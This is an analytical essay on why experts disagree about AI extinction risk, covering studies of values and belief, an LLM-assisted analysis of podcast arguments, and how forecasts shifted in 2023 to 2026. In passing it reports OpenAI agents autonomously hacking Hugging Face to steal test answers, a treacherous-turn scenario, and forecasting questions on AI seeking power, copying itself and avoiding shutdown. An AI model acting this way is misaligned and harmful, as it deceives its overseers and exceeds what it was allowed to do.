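Knowledge can strengthen the influence of values on beliefs about risk. In 2012 the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues reported that Americans with egalitarian and communitarian worldviews saw more danger in climate change than those with hierarchical and individualist ones. The gap was wider among people who knew more science and were better with numbers. Kahan argues that people benefit from agreeing with their community, and that skilled reasoners are better at finding reasons to agree. If the same is true of AI, the best-informed researchers could be the most divided by their values.

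In a later experiment, Kahan's team gave people a table of numbers and described it either as a trial of a skin cream or as a study of a gun ban. People who were good with numbers interpreted the skin cream results more accurately. With the gun ban, their advantage was much greater when the correct answer suited their politics.

Critics point out that people with different politics already have different beliefs about guns, and that a Bayesian can reasonably check a surprising result more carefully. Attempts to repeat the gun experiment have had mixed results. The climate study did not assign scientific knowledge at random, so well-informed people on each side may simply have read more of the sources they trusted. A study of AI researchers should therefore record their estimates before showing them new evidence. It should also control for familiarity with AI safety, which Field found is associated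 with greater concern.

People may also say things they don't quite believe to support their side. To test this, John Bullock and colleagues paid some Americans for correct answers to factual questions about politics, such as how the economy had performed under a particular president. Even small payments cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half, and paying people to admit that they didn't know reduced it further. Part of the apparent disagreement about facts therefore came from people supporting their side, though payment can't remove a bias that people don't know they have.

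Researchers can't pay people for correct answers about extinction, but they could pay a random half of participants for accurate forecasts of AI progress over the next year. If people with different values disagreed only when unpaid, their unpaid answers would partly be displays of loyalty. The 2022 tournament offered everyone rewards, so we can't use it to measure how much the rewards changed people's answers.

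*An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test of whether ideology makes people resist evidence. The researchers had published conflicting work on whether conservatives are more prone to rigid thinking, extremists are, or people of all political views are equally prone to it. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and rejected 43 because at least one researcher thought each was flawed. They kept the measure of how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence.

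In two preregistered studies with 6,181 Americans, participants rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, read evidence supporting them, and rated them again. The statements came in matched pairs. For example, some people read that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents, while others read that state economies do better under Republican governors. The researchers chose sources that liberals and conservatives had trusted about equally in an earlier test with about 2,000 people.

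Most people moved towards the evidence. In the combined data, people who were one standard deviation more conservative moved about one point less on average, and people who were one standard deviation more extreme moved about 1.0 to 1.5 points less. These differences are tiny, since people could move up to 100 points in either direction. They suggest that ideology has little general effect on how people respond to evidence, though it could matter more on subjects people care strongly about.

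The researchers agreed on the results but interpreted them differently. Some thought the consistent difference between conservatives and liberals supported the theory that conservatives are more rigid. Others thought the difference was so small that it supported the theory that both sides are alike. The researchers had chosen not to decide beforehand how large an effect would have to be to matter. A similar study of AI risk should set that threshold in advance, and should pair alarming findings with equally strong reassuring ones from sources that both skeptics and concerned experts trust.

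### Finding out what causes a correlation

A real correlation between values and estimates of AI risk might still explain little of the disagreement. Suppose the base-10 log-odds of people's estimates have a standard deviation of 1, which is a tenfold difference in odds. If a value has a correlation of 0.2 with those log-odds, the expected difference between two people four standard deviations apart on that value is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 in log-odds, or a factor of about 6 in odds. Nora's and Hugo's odds differ by a factor of 208. The correlation would have to be about 0.58 to predict a gap that large from the same difference in values.

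Even a stronger correlation wouldn't show that values shaped the estimates, because beliefs can also shape values, and a shared community can shape both.

An experiment could separate these explanations by changing who benefits from a finding while keeping the evidence the same. Experimenters would first measure the values of several hundred AI researchers and forecasters. A few weeks later, all the participants would read the same report that an AI system had deceived its testers, and estimate the probability that a second laboratory would reproduce the result within a month.

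Before each participant answered, the organisers would toss a coin to choose between a group campaigning for a pause in AI development and one campaigning for faster development. The chosen group would receive $100 if the result was reproduced. Participants would know that the choice was random, so it would give them no evidence about whether the result was true. The second laboratory wouldn't know about the donations. Participants would earn a small bonus for accuracy.

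An unbiased person would give the same probability whichever way the coin landed. If supporters of a pause gave higher probabilities when their own side would benefit, their wishes would be influencing their beliefs. The organisers could check whether the effect was larger in people with particular values, such as those who cared most about liberty.

The experiment would test only how people respond to a new finding, so it should go together with a study that follows students from before they learn about AI risk until several years later. The three explanations predict different results:

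| Cause of the correlation | Coin-toss experiment | Students followed over time |
|---|---|---|
| Values shape beliefs | Estimates move towards the outcome people want | Early values predict later changes in estimates |
| Beliefs shape values | No effect | Early estimates predict later changes in values |
| A shared community shapes both | No effect | Both change after students join the community |

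Students' early values could also predict their later estimates even if the students weren't biased, because those who care about future generations may read more about extinction. If the long-term study found such a link but the coin toss had no effect, differences in reading would be a more likely explanation than wishful thinking.

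## What public arguments about AI risk turn on: facts, causes or morals

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) sorted the kinds of reasons people gave for their views about AI on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, which features long interviews with researchers, executives and writers. They concluded that optimists and pessimists about AI disagree mainly about how the world works and hardly at all about moral values. But their method could easily miss a disagreement about values, and some people say openly that values are part of why they disagree with others.

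### How the researchers took the arguments apart

The December 2025 version of the study covers 463 transcripts from 2018 to April 2025. Language models did most of the work. GPT-4.1 divided each transcript by topic. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then separately summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects, and GPT-4.1 merged the summaries. The same three models turned these into *reasoning chains*, each made up of a conclusion, the premises that support it and the links between them. The researchers used five types of premise:

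- **Factual:** something is or was the case.
- **Forecast:** something will happen.
- **Causal:** one thing leads to another or prevents it.
- **Definitional:** a word has a certain meaning.
- **Moral:** something is good or bad.

Speakers rarely state every step, so the models also added the unstated premises that a chain needed to make sense. Nearly 96% of chains contained at least one.

The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one and used the models to look for the *root* of each disagreement, meaning a conflict between premises that doesn't depend on any earlier conflict. For existential risk, 26 optimistic and 43 pessimistic conclusions made 1,118 pairs, and the models found a real disagreement in 1,072 of them.

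### One chain from each side

Yann LeCun concluded that it's implausible that a superintelligence will suddenly emerge, escape human control and wipe out humanity. These are the main premises, in shortened form:

1. AI will reach human-level general ability gradually, not in a single event (forecast).
2. Gradual progress leaves time to develop safety measures (causal, unstated).
3. Intelligence doesn't in itself bring a desire to dominate (factual).
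4. People can control how AI behaves through its design (factual).
5. Jet engines became safe through decades of small improvements (factual), and AI safety will follow a similar pattern (causal, unstated).
6. Scenarios based on false assumptions about technology are implausible (definitional, unstated).

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, concluded that superintelligent AI poses overwhelming risks that people can't adequately control. The models extracted 31 premises, including these:

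1. Modern AI emerges from training processes that people poorly understand, so its dangers are unpredictable (factual).
2. Nobody can test for every dangerous behaviour (factual).
3. Controlling superintelligence is impossible (factual).
4. A single failure could be irreversible and fatal to humanity (causal).
5. A worldwide pause isn't feasible (factual).
6. The destruction of humanity would be bad (moral, unstated).
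7. Unavoidable catastrophic risks are morally unacceptable (moral, unstated).

The models traced the disagreement to LeCun's fourth premise and Yampolskiy's third, and classified it as factual. They could reasonably have classified it as causal, since it concerns what good design can achieve, or as a forecast, since nobody has yet built a superintelligence to control. Under any of these labels, LeCun could accept both of Yampolskiy's moral premises and still reject his conclusion.

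### What the disagreements were about

In September 2026, Truong and colleagues revised the study, adding episodes and a third debate, about AI and human relationships. The revision covers 209 conclusions about existential risk, up from 82. The table shows the types of root in each debate. The last row gives the share of roots that would be moral if roots had the same mix of types as premises.

| Type of root | Existential risk, 2025 | Existential risk, 2026 | Jobs, 2026 | Relationships, 2026 |
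|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 37% | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Forecast | 27% | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| Factual | 19% | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Definitional | 17% | 4% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Moral | 1% | 11% | 7% | 30% |
| Moral, if roots matched premises | 15% | 17% | 16% | 26% |

The researchers sorted the causal disagreements about existential risk into 12 themes and found the same conflict in all of them. Optimists tended to think that engineers design AI and can therefore decide how it behaves. Pessimists tended to think that its behaviour emerges from a complex process and can surprise the people who built it.

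On jobs, the 2025 version compared only seven optimistic conclusions with six pessimistic ones. About 59% of the roots of disagreement were causal premises, and none were moral. Most of the causal premises concerned whether history is a reliable guide, since past technologies created jobs as well as destroying them, but AI might be able to do the new jobs too. When more data was added, forecasts overtook causal premises as the most common root.

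The share of existential-risk disputes rooted in morals rose from 1% to 11% between the two versions, so it is no longer negligible. The share rooted in definitions fell by a similar number of percentage points, so the models may partly have relabelled the same kinds of dispute, though the researchers also changed the data. Moral roots were still about five percentage points less common than expected from the mix of premises (95% interval roughly three to eight).

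When the researchers counted every conflict in a pair of chains, not just the roots, 16% were moral, about the share expected from the mix of premises. Many moral conflicts therefore seem to follow from other disagreements. For example, two people may disagree about whether it's wrong to build superintelligence because they disagree about whether anyone can control it.

The debate about relationships is the best evidence that the method can find moral disagreement where people express it. Guests disagreed about whether AI companions relieve loneliness or displace human partners, and about whether a bond with a machine is worth having. In this debate, 30% of the roots of disagreement were moral.

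### How far to trust the sorting

Human checkers accepted 196 of 200 reasoning chains in the revised study. This supports the quality of the chains, but finding and labelling the root of a disagreement is a separate and harder task. For existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude both found 74% of the conflicts on the final list, and both tied 60% to exactly the same premises. When they found the same conflict, they agreed on its type 85% of the time.

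Models can also agree with each other and still be wrong. In earlier work, Koçak and colleagues found that language models diagnose the sources of conflicts nearly as well as people do, but too often attribute conflicts to differences in causal beliefs. The same error in this study would inflate its main finding.

Other choices may have inflated the moral share. The researchers reclassified 11 oddly labelled conflicts about existential risk by hand. One was a dispute over whether it's valid to assign a probability to the risk at all, which they counted as moral even though it is a disagreement about standards of evidence. Eleven of more than 19,000 conflicts are too few to change the totals, but the models may have classified similar disputes as moral too.

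### Values that nobody mentions

In the 2025 version, more than 90% of moral premises were unstated, so most of the values in the analysis came from the models, which filled the gaps with whatever made an argument coherent. In Yampolskiy's chain, this produced statements that almost everyone accepts, such as that human extinction would be bad. The models would probably have supplied the same premise for a speaker who cared only slightly about extinction as for one who cared about nothing else. Truong and colleagues suggest that speakers leave their values out because they consider them uncontroversial. That seems right for "extinction is bad", but not for how much extra risk of extinction people should accept to cure diseases sooner.

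The study's format leaves little room for such trade-offs, because each moral premise is a judgment that something is good or bad, with no measure of how it compares with anything else. Two guests who both want AI to benefit humanity and avoid disaster may make very different choices when they can't fully have both. To find out whether guests differ in this way, researchers could send them their own chains, ask them to correct the unstated premises, and ask how much risk they would accept for a given benefit.

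The method also can't detect wishful thinking. A root comes first in the logic of an argument, but the speaker may not have thought of it first. A guest might want AI development to continue, look for a reason, and settle on the claim that engineers can control AI. The models would record a factual premise. Truong and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They assume speakers are coherent but not that they are sincere, and they make no claims about where differences in reasoning come from. The study is therefore evidence about whether people argue from different values, but not about whether values bias their credences.

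The results also depend on Fridman's choice of guests. More than 60% of those who discussed AI risk were academics or technology executives, and few guests came from government, where weighing risks against benefits is part of the job. Executives speaking to a large audience also have a reason to say that their products are safe, rather than that the danger is worth it. The guests mostly weren't answering each other. The researchers compared separate interviews, some years apart, so the guests' forecasts may have differed because they knew different things at the time.

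### People who say their values differ

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, has named values as a point of difference. In April 2024, in the thread *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett listed ideas that lead to more optimism about AI and less support for heavy regulation than is usual among effective altruists. In another comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett distinguished differences in values from differences in belief.

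On values, Barnett would in many cases accept a non-negligible increase in existential risk in exchange for faster AI progress, and called such trade-offs nearly taboo among effective altruists. Barnett is largely comfortable with humans losing power to AI, and considers a preference for keeping humans in charge an arbitrary bias towards our own species.

On beliefs, Barnett doubts that alignment is very important for reducing the risk, and thinks it matters more whether humans and AIs with different goals will have reasons to compromise instead of fighting. Barnett also thinks people overrate the danger of a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI pretends to share human goals until it is strong enough to act against us.

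Barnett was apparently replying to someone who had pointed out that their estimates of existential risk were similar to those of other effective altruists, and said that these deeper differences matter at least as much. If so, this is a real example of people with similar risk estimates wanting different policies, partly because of their values. It also shows how values can affect the answer to a survey question. If the question counts permanent human disempowerment as a catastrophe, someone who doesn't mind disempowerment could give a high probability without being worried.

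Barnett thinks most people also accept such trade-offs. Elsewhere, Barnett cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the most straightforward way, did not find human extinction "uniquely bad". Barnett also pointed out that greenhouse gas emissions have kept rising despite decades of concern, because people want cheap energy. Rising emissions are weaker evidence than the study, because one car makes almost no difference to the climate, so even a person who cares deeply about it may keep driving.

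The economist Robin Hanson thinks that fear of AI is partly fear of descendants with different values. He sees AIs as our descendants, and our human descendants' values would change even without AI. In an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith says Hanson's complaint is that people worried about AI treat AIs as an alien group and want too much control over the values that shape the future. Carlsmith finds parts of this implausible but thinks Hanson has identified a real discomfort.

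Hanson and a pessimist could agree that machines will eventually replace biological humans and disagree only about whether that is bad. A few podcast guests took a view similar to Hanson's. Four argued that AI could carry life from Earth into space even if humans died out, and another thought extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by disease, because AI might go on to do something interesting. Truong and colleagues counted these arguments as optimistic, so an "optimist" may either expect humans to survive or not mind if they die out.

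This kind of disagreement doesn't explain why two people give different probabilities that fewer than 5,000 humans will be alive in 2100. It is also about what AIs would be like as well as about values, because Hanson's critics can reply that AIs might have goals far stranger than any human culture's, or no inner life at all.

### When the evidence runs out

Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* makes a broader claim, that most debates about AI "aren't really about evidence". Nobody has seen superintelligence or a fully automated economy, so the evidence is compatible with several conclusions. According to the essay, people choose between them using philosophy, political intuition and sometimes tribal loyalty. It lists five underlying questions:

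- Can language models be conscious?
- Should governments regulate AI before harms appear, or learn from experience?
- Does greater capability tend to bring human values with it?
- Can language models produce new explanations, or only recombine old ones?
- Will AI replace workers or make them more productive?

The podcast study partly supports this. Factual premises about the past or present made up 39% of the premises in disagreements about existential risk, but only 19% of the roots. Truong and colleagues also think that evidence can do little to settle some causal questions, such as whether the danger comes from human misuse or from advanced AI itself.

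But a debate that current evidence can't settle may still be about facts. Only the question about regulation clearly depends on how people weigh different mistakes. The ones about capability, new explanations and jobs involve predictions that people can test as AI develops. Consciousness is harder to test, but it could matter a lot to Hanson's argument. The essay contrasts the philosopher David Chalmers, who gives a 25% chance that AI will be conscious within a decade, with the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who sees no plausible path to consciousness for language models. Someone who shared Hanson's values and Seth's doubts might see a future containing only such machines as a disaster.

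Cosmos Institute also argues that people's answers to the five questions tend to go together because they come from the same temperament, such as a tendency to see uncertainty as a reason to act, or as a reason to wait. The essay offers no data for this. One of its examples is that people who favour precaution often also believe that an AI can combine high intelligence with any goal. A simpler explanation is that this belief gives people a good reason to be cautious, whatever their temperament. A link between two answers that have no logical connection, such as those on consciousness and jobs, would be better evidence for the essay's theory.

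## Who changed their minds as AI outran the forecasts, 2023 to 2026

Between the 2023 debate and the end of 2026, AI improved faster than almost anyone had forecast. Skeptics and concerned experts saw mostly the same surprising results, so these years are a rough test of why they disagree. People could have changed their minds about when powerful AI will arrive, how likely a catastrophe is, or what to do about it. In 2026, several well-known forecasters moved their dates for powerful AI much earlier, but there is much less evidence that risk estimates converged.

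### How large the surprise was

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had expected. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had forecast faster progress than most people but was still far off on mathematics and programming.

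| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
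| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast is the median from a survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Most forecasters expected AI to have had no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says they were right. Skeptics who expect new technology to spread slowly can therefore say these years partly confirm their view, while concerned experts can cite the test scores in support of theirs.

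The surprise also did little to show which group of forecasters to trust. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. (These are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize.) Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, so the result surprised all three groups about equally. The experts disagreed more among themselves, with the most optimistic quarter giving at least a 50% chance by 2030 and the most pessimistic quarter giving 10% or less.

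### When powerful AI will arrive

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) summarises a new forecast that the group behind *AI 2027* published on 10 November 2026. All the authors now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By then, a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The same month, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported a similar shift at Sentinel, a forecasting group, and Dwarkesh Patel announced one in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*.

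| Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier forecast | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029, from its most bullish author | Likely in 2027 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | 2031 | About 2028 |
| Patel | Superintelligence, or AI that matches the best experts in every field | At least the better part of a decade away | By 2030 |

The milestones differ, but Patel started furthest from the AI Futures Project and has moved much closer to it. Different information or different priors would produce this pattern as evidence accumulated. It's harder to explain by what people hope for. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, Daniel Kokotajlo said the new forecast left him feeling fear, sadness and anger. (Someone who has warned of danger for years might still have a reason to expect it soon.)

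Forecasters have not all converged. In the debate Patel hosted in late November, Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. The other forecasters aren't independent of each other, since they read the same reports and Patel interviews many of the people who write them.

The AI Futures Project relied most on a report by METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. METR estimated that a combined score for Anthropic's internal models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed, which implies a roughly 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was less than 4% in the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model.

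But the figure of 1.9 depends on how METR judged the difficulty of the tests. Under other assumptions, it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and at 1.1 the part due to AI would be only about 8%. METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power couldn't explain the change, but removed the supporting evidence from the public version of the report, as 凤凰网 notes. Readers had to decide how far to trust METR, so the same report could reasonably shift their views by different amounts.

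The AI Futures Project had changed its dates before. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year when they published *AI 2027* (2025), but their medians were somewhat later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 at the start of 2026 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead) reported slightly shorter timelines again.

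All three of the group's 2026 updates therefore went in the same direction. A Bayesian shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next change of mind, so a long run of updates in one direction would suggest that the group was reacting too little each time. Three updates are too few to show that, since three coin tosses all match one time in four. Todd admits to a similar error. He often forecast a pace halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but AI progress kept to the faster trend.

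### Who has become more worried

In September 2026, Paul Christiano said he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). His view of the danger may have changed entirely because he expects powerful AI sooner. Someone who has always put the risk from powerful AI at 20% will see no near-term danger while they expect such AI in 2045, and a great deal once they expect it in 2027.

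Other prominent warnings don't show whether the person giving them changed their mind. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios. Without an earlier figure from him, we can't tell whether recent progress raised his estimate.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2025. Gowers mainly argued then that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us, and that it wasn't clear AIs would have any. He now regards this as the kind of first objection that people worried about AI have long had answers to. He takes the risk more seriously, but is still too uncertain to defend a particular estimate.

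Several things contributed to the change. Gowers accepted an invitation to advise a new institute for mathematicians working on AI safety and decided to think harder about the subject. Gowers then learned disturbing details about OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, and read the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares within a day. The information explanation seems to fit this case, since the arguments had been available for years and Gowers hadn't studied them.

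But Gowers also says that part of the reason was fear of the moral responsibilities that would come with believing the risk was high, such as having to make a big effort to reduce it for the sake of a young grandson. Gowers compares this to never reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after hearing that nobody could read it and stay a meat-eater. Here a wish affected a belief by keeping Gowers from reading the arguments, not by distorting how Gowers weighed them. A study that measured only people's reactions to evidence would miss this kind of bias and would class a person in Gowers's earlier position as uninformed.

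There is less evidence about the leading skeptics. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published their joint essay with members of the *AI 2027* team in November 2025, so it can't show how they responded to the surprises of 2026. The critic Gary Marcus dismissed a forecast by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as "pure fantasy". Todd counts that forecast among the few that anticipated AI's progress in mathematics. Marcus was wrong about what AI could do, but that doesn't show what he now thinks about the risk of extinction.

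### Same news, different policies

Faster progress has strengthened some people's support for a slowdown. In 2025, the *AI 2027* team presented its scenario as a prediction, not a recommendation. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow the most advanced AI development if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027. Their argument depends on timing, because they think companies aren't on track to align such a system by then.

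The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, draws the opposite conclusion from the speed of the race. If China pulled ahead on AI, Bessent said, "then nothing else matters". On this view, the closer powerful AI is, the more harm a pause would do. Agreeing about timing can therefore make two people disagree more about policy.

People with similar fears can also act differently. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but thought Anthropic was trying its best. They may differ in how much risk they are willing to help create, or only in how they judge their employer.

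Gowers changed course without settling on a probability. The stakes seemed high enough to Gowers to justify having more people think about the problem, and Gowers points out that reducing the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. That argument applies whether someone puts the risk at 1% or 30%.

### What has happened to the 2023 cruxes

One question Rosenberg and colleagues asked in 2023 was whether, by 2030, an AI system would be "responsible for the solution" to the Collatz conjecture (an easily stated but unsolved problem about sequences of numbers), one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list, or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. An AI system would count as responsible if someone had found the key pieces of the solution by prompting it. A panel of researchers from Open Philanthropy would decide whether this had happened.

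OpenAI met this condition on 8 September 2026, when it published an AI's solution to Navier–Stokes, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. A computer has checked the proof. The panel makes the formal decision, but the condition's wording gives it little basis for deciding otherwise.

The table gives each group's median answers for this event and five others. The first figure in each cell is the chance of the event, and the second is the risk of existential catastrophe if it happens.

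| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of the listed mathematical problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 0.12% | Met |
| Developers try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30%, 30% | 5%, 0.20% | Close, perhaps met |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20%, 6% | 3%, 0.10% | Looks unlikely |
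| AI, unasked, writes and releases software that is better at writing AI | 10%, 30% | 2%, 0.21% | AI speeds up research, but at people's request |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, 25% | 1%, 1% | Open |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25%, 25% | 10%, 0.10% | No large effect from AI so far |

The Hugging Face incident comes close to the second event. The question counts autonomous hacking as power-seeking, and OpenAI's agents hacked autonomously. Axios reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its development of advanced models, but the answer depends on whether it disabled the particular models responsible. The incident is also relevant to the evaluators' question, although breaking into another company to steal test answers doesn't show that an AI can copy itself or avoid being switched off.

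The five alignment researchers are Christiano, Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. Christiano's recent warning and Soares's book suggest that neither will halve his estimate of the risk. If neither does, the crux can resolve positively only if the other three all halve theirs. If it doesn't, the concerned group's median would be about 32%, while the skeptics' would stay at 0.10%. This was the strongest divergent crux in 2023, and it now seems likely to widen the gap between the groups.

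### Predicted and actual reactions to the mathematics

The skeptics expected the mathematical result to barely change their risk estimates. Their median estimate was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't, and at least half of those who answered wouldn't have changed their estimates at all. The concerned group's medians were 20% if it happened and 23.75% if it didn't, so the result would, if anything, have made its members slightly less worried.

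The skeptics had also thought the event twice as likely as the concerned group did, so the fact that it happened favours the skeptics' forecast by a likelihood ratio of two. However, people spent only about ten minutes on the question. AI experts had done better on the resolved questions from the 2022 tournament. Together these results make it hard to argue that the more worried side simply understood AI's progress better.

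Some people reacted strongly to AI's success in mathematics. Patel named it as a major reason for expecting powerful AI sooner. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, immediately announced that he was moving from mathematics to AI safety. According to Gowers, Tsimerman saw little future for the kind of research he enjoyed and was very worried that AI could kill everyone. The first reason is about careers in mathematics, and his worry about AI killing everyone may not have come from its mathematical results. Gowers doesn't cite those results as a reason for taking the risk more seriously.

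These reactions don't contradict the 2023 predictions, because Patel's change was about timing and the participants had predicted changes in their risk estimates. But the event was more striking than the one they had to imagine, which was a single solution at any time before 2030. The actual solution came more than three years before that deadline, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. People also predict their own reactions badly. For example, some concerned participants mispredicted their reactions to new AI policies in 2023.

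Asking the same 22 people again would give the best comparison, and James's answer would be especially useful. In 2023 James, a skeptic, told an opponent that advanced AI would take longer to arrive than people thought. James also expected delays before it became misaligned and before it could kill everyone. If James now accepts that the first delay has largely disappeared, James's estimate for 2100 should rise, though the other two delays could keep it low. If the estimate has not changed at all, that would need a new explanation.

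### Why agreement on timing can leave the risk gap open

Suppose Nora got her 0.12% by combining a 1% chance that powerful AI would arrive by 2100 with a 12% chance of catastrophe if it did. If she then learned that it will arrive in 2028, she should raise her estimate to 12%. But if she had put the chance of arrival at 90% and the risk afterwards at 0.13%, the same news would raise her estimate only to 0.13%.

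The skeptics in 2023 were closer to the second case, since they already thought AI would very probably master most mental work by 2100. For many of them, faster progress confirms what they expected to happen eventually.

An earlier arrival also leaves more years in which something could go wrong. Suppose Nora and Hugo had both expected powerful AI in 2060 and thought the yearly risk would be constant after that. If it arrives in 2028 instead, the dangerous period before 2100 grows from 40 years to 72. Nora's estimate rises to about 0.22% and Hugo's to 33%. Although they agree about timing, Hugo's odds are now 228 times Nora's, compared with 208 before.

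The model leaves out the time researchers have to prepare. Someone who thinks safety depends on that time could reasonably become far more worried about AI arriving in 2028 than in 2060. Nora and Hugo would then disagree about whether researchers need the extra 32 years, which is a factual question.

If skeptics' risk estimates haven't moved, the estimates may never have depended on slow progress, or skeptics may be waiting for evidence of serious harm rather than evidence of ability. They may also give more weight to the economy's slow response, or be protecting a belief they would like to keep. The most suspicious case would be someone who used to defend a low estimate by saying that AI would progress slowly, now accepts that this was wrong, and defends the same estimate on new grounds.

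### The problem with public converts

Public announcements are a poor guide to how many people have changed their minds, or in which direction. In a group of 1,000 experts, for example, 50 might become much more worried and another 50 less worried by the same amount, leaving average concern unchanged. If 20 of the newly worried published essays but only two of the newly reassured did, readers would see ten times as many essays from people who had become more worried.

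The news favours stories about people who changed their minds. A Fields medallist who gives up mathematics to work on AI safety attracts attention, while a superforecaster who looks at the same results and keeps an estimate of 0.4% has little reason to write about it. People inside AI companies who issue warnings may also have other motives. Axios quoted the New York politician Alex Bores as saying that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

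Surveying the same people repeatedly avoids most of this problem, provided that those who change their minds don't drop out more often than others. The questions about timing, risk and preferred policies should be worded the same way each time. The surveys could also include the skeptics' most informative question from 2023, about the median superforecaster's risk estimate, without waiting until 2030.
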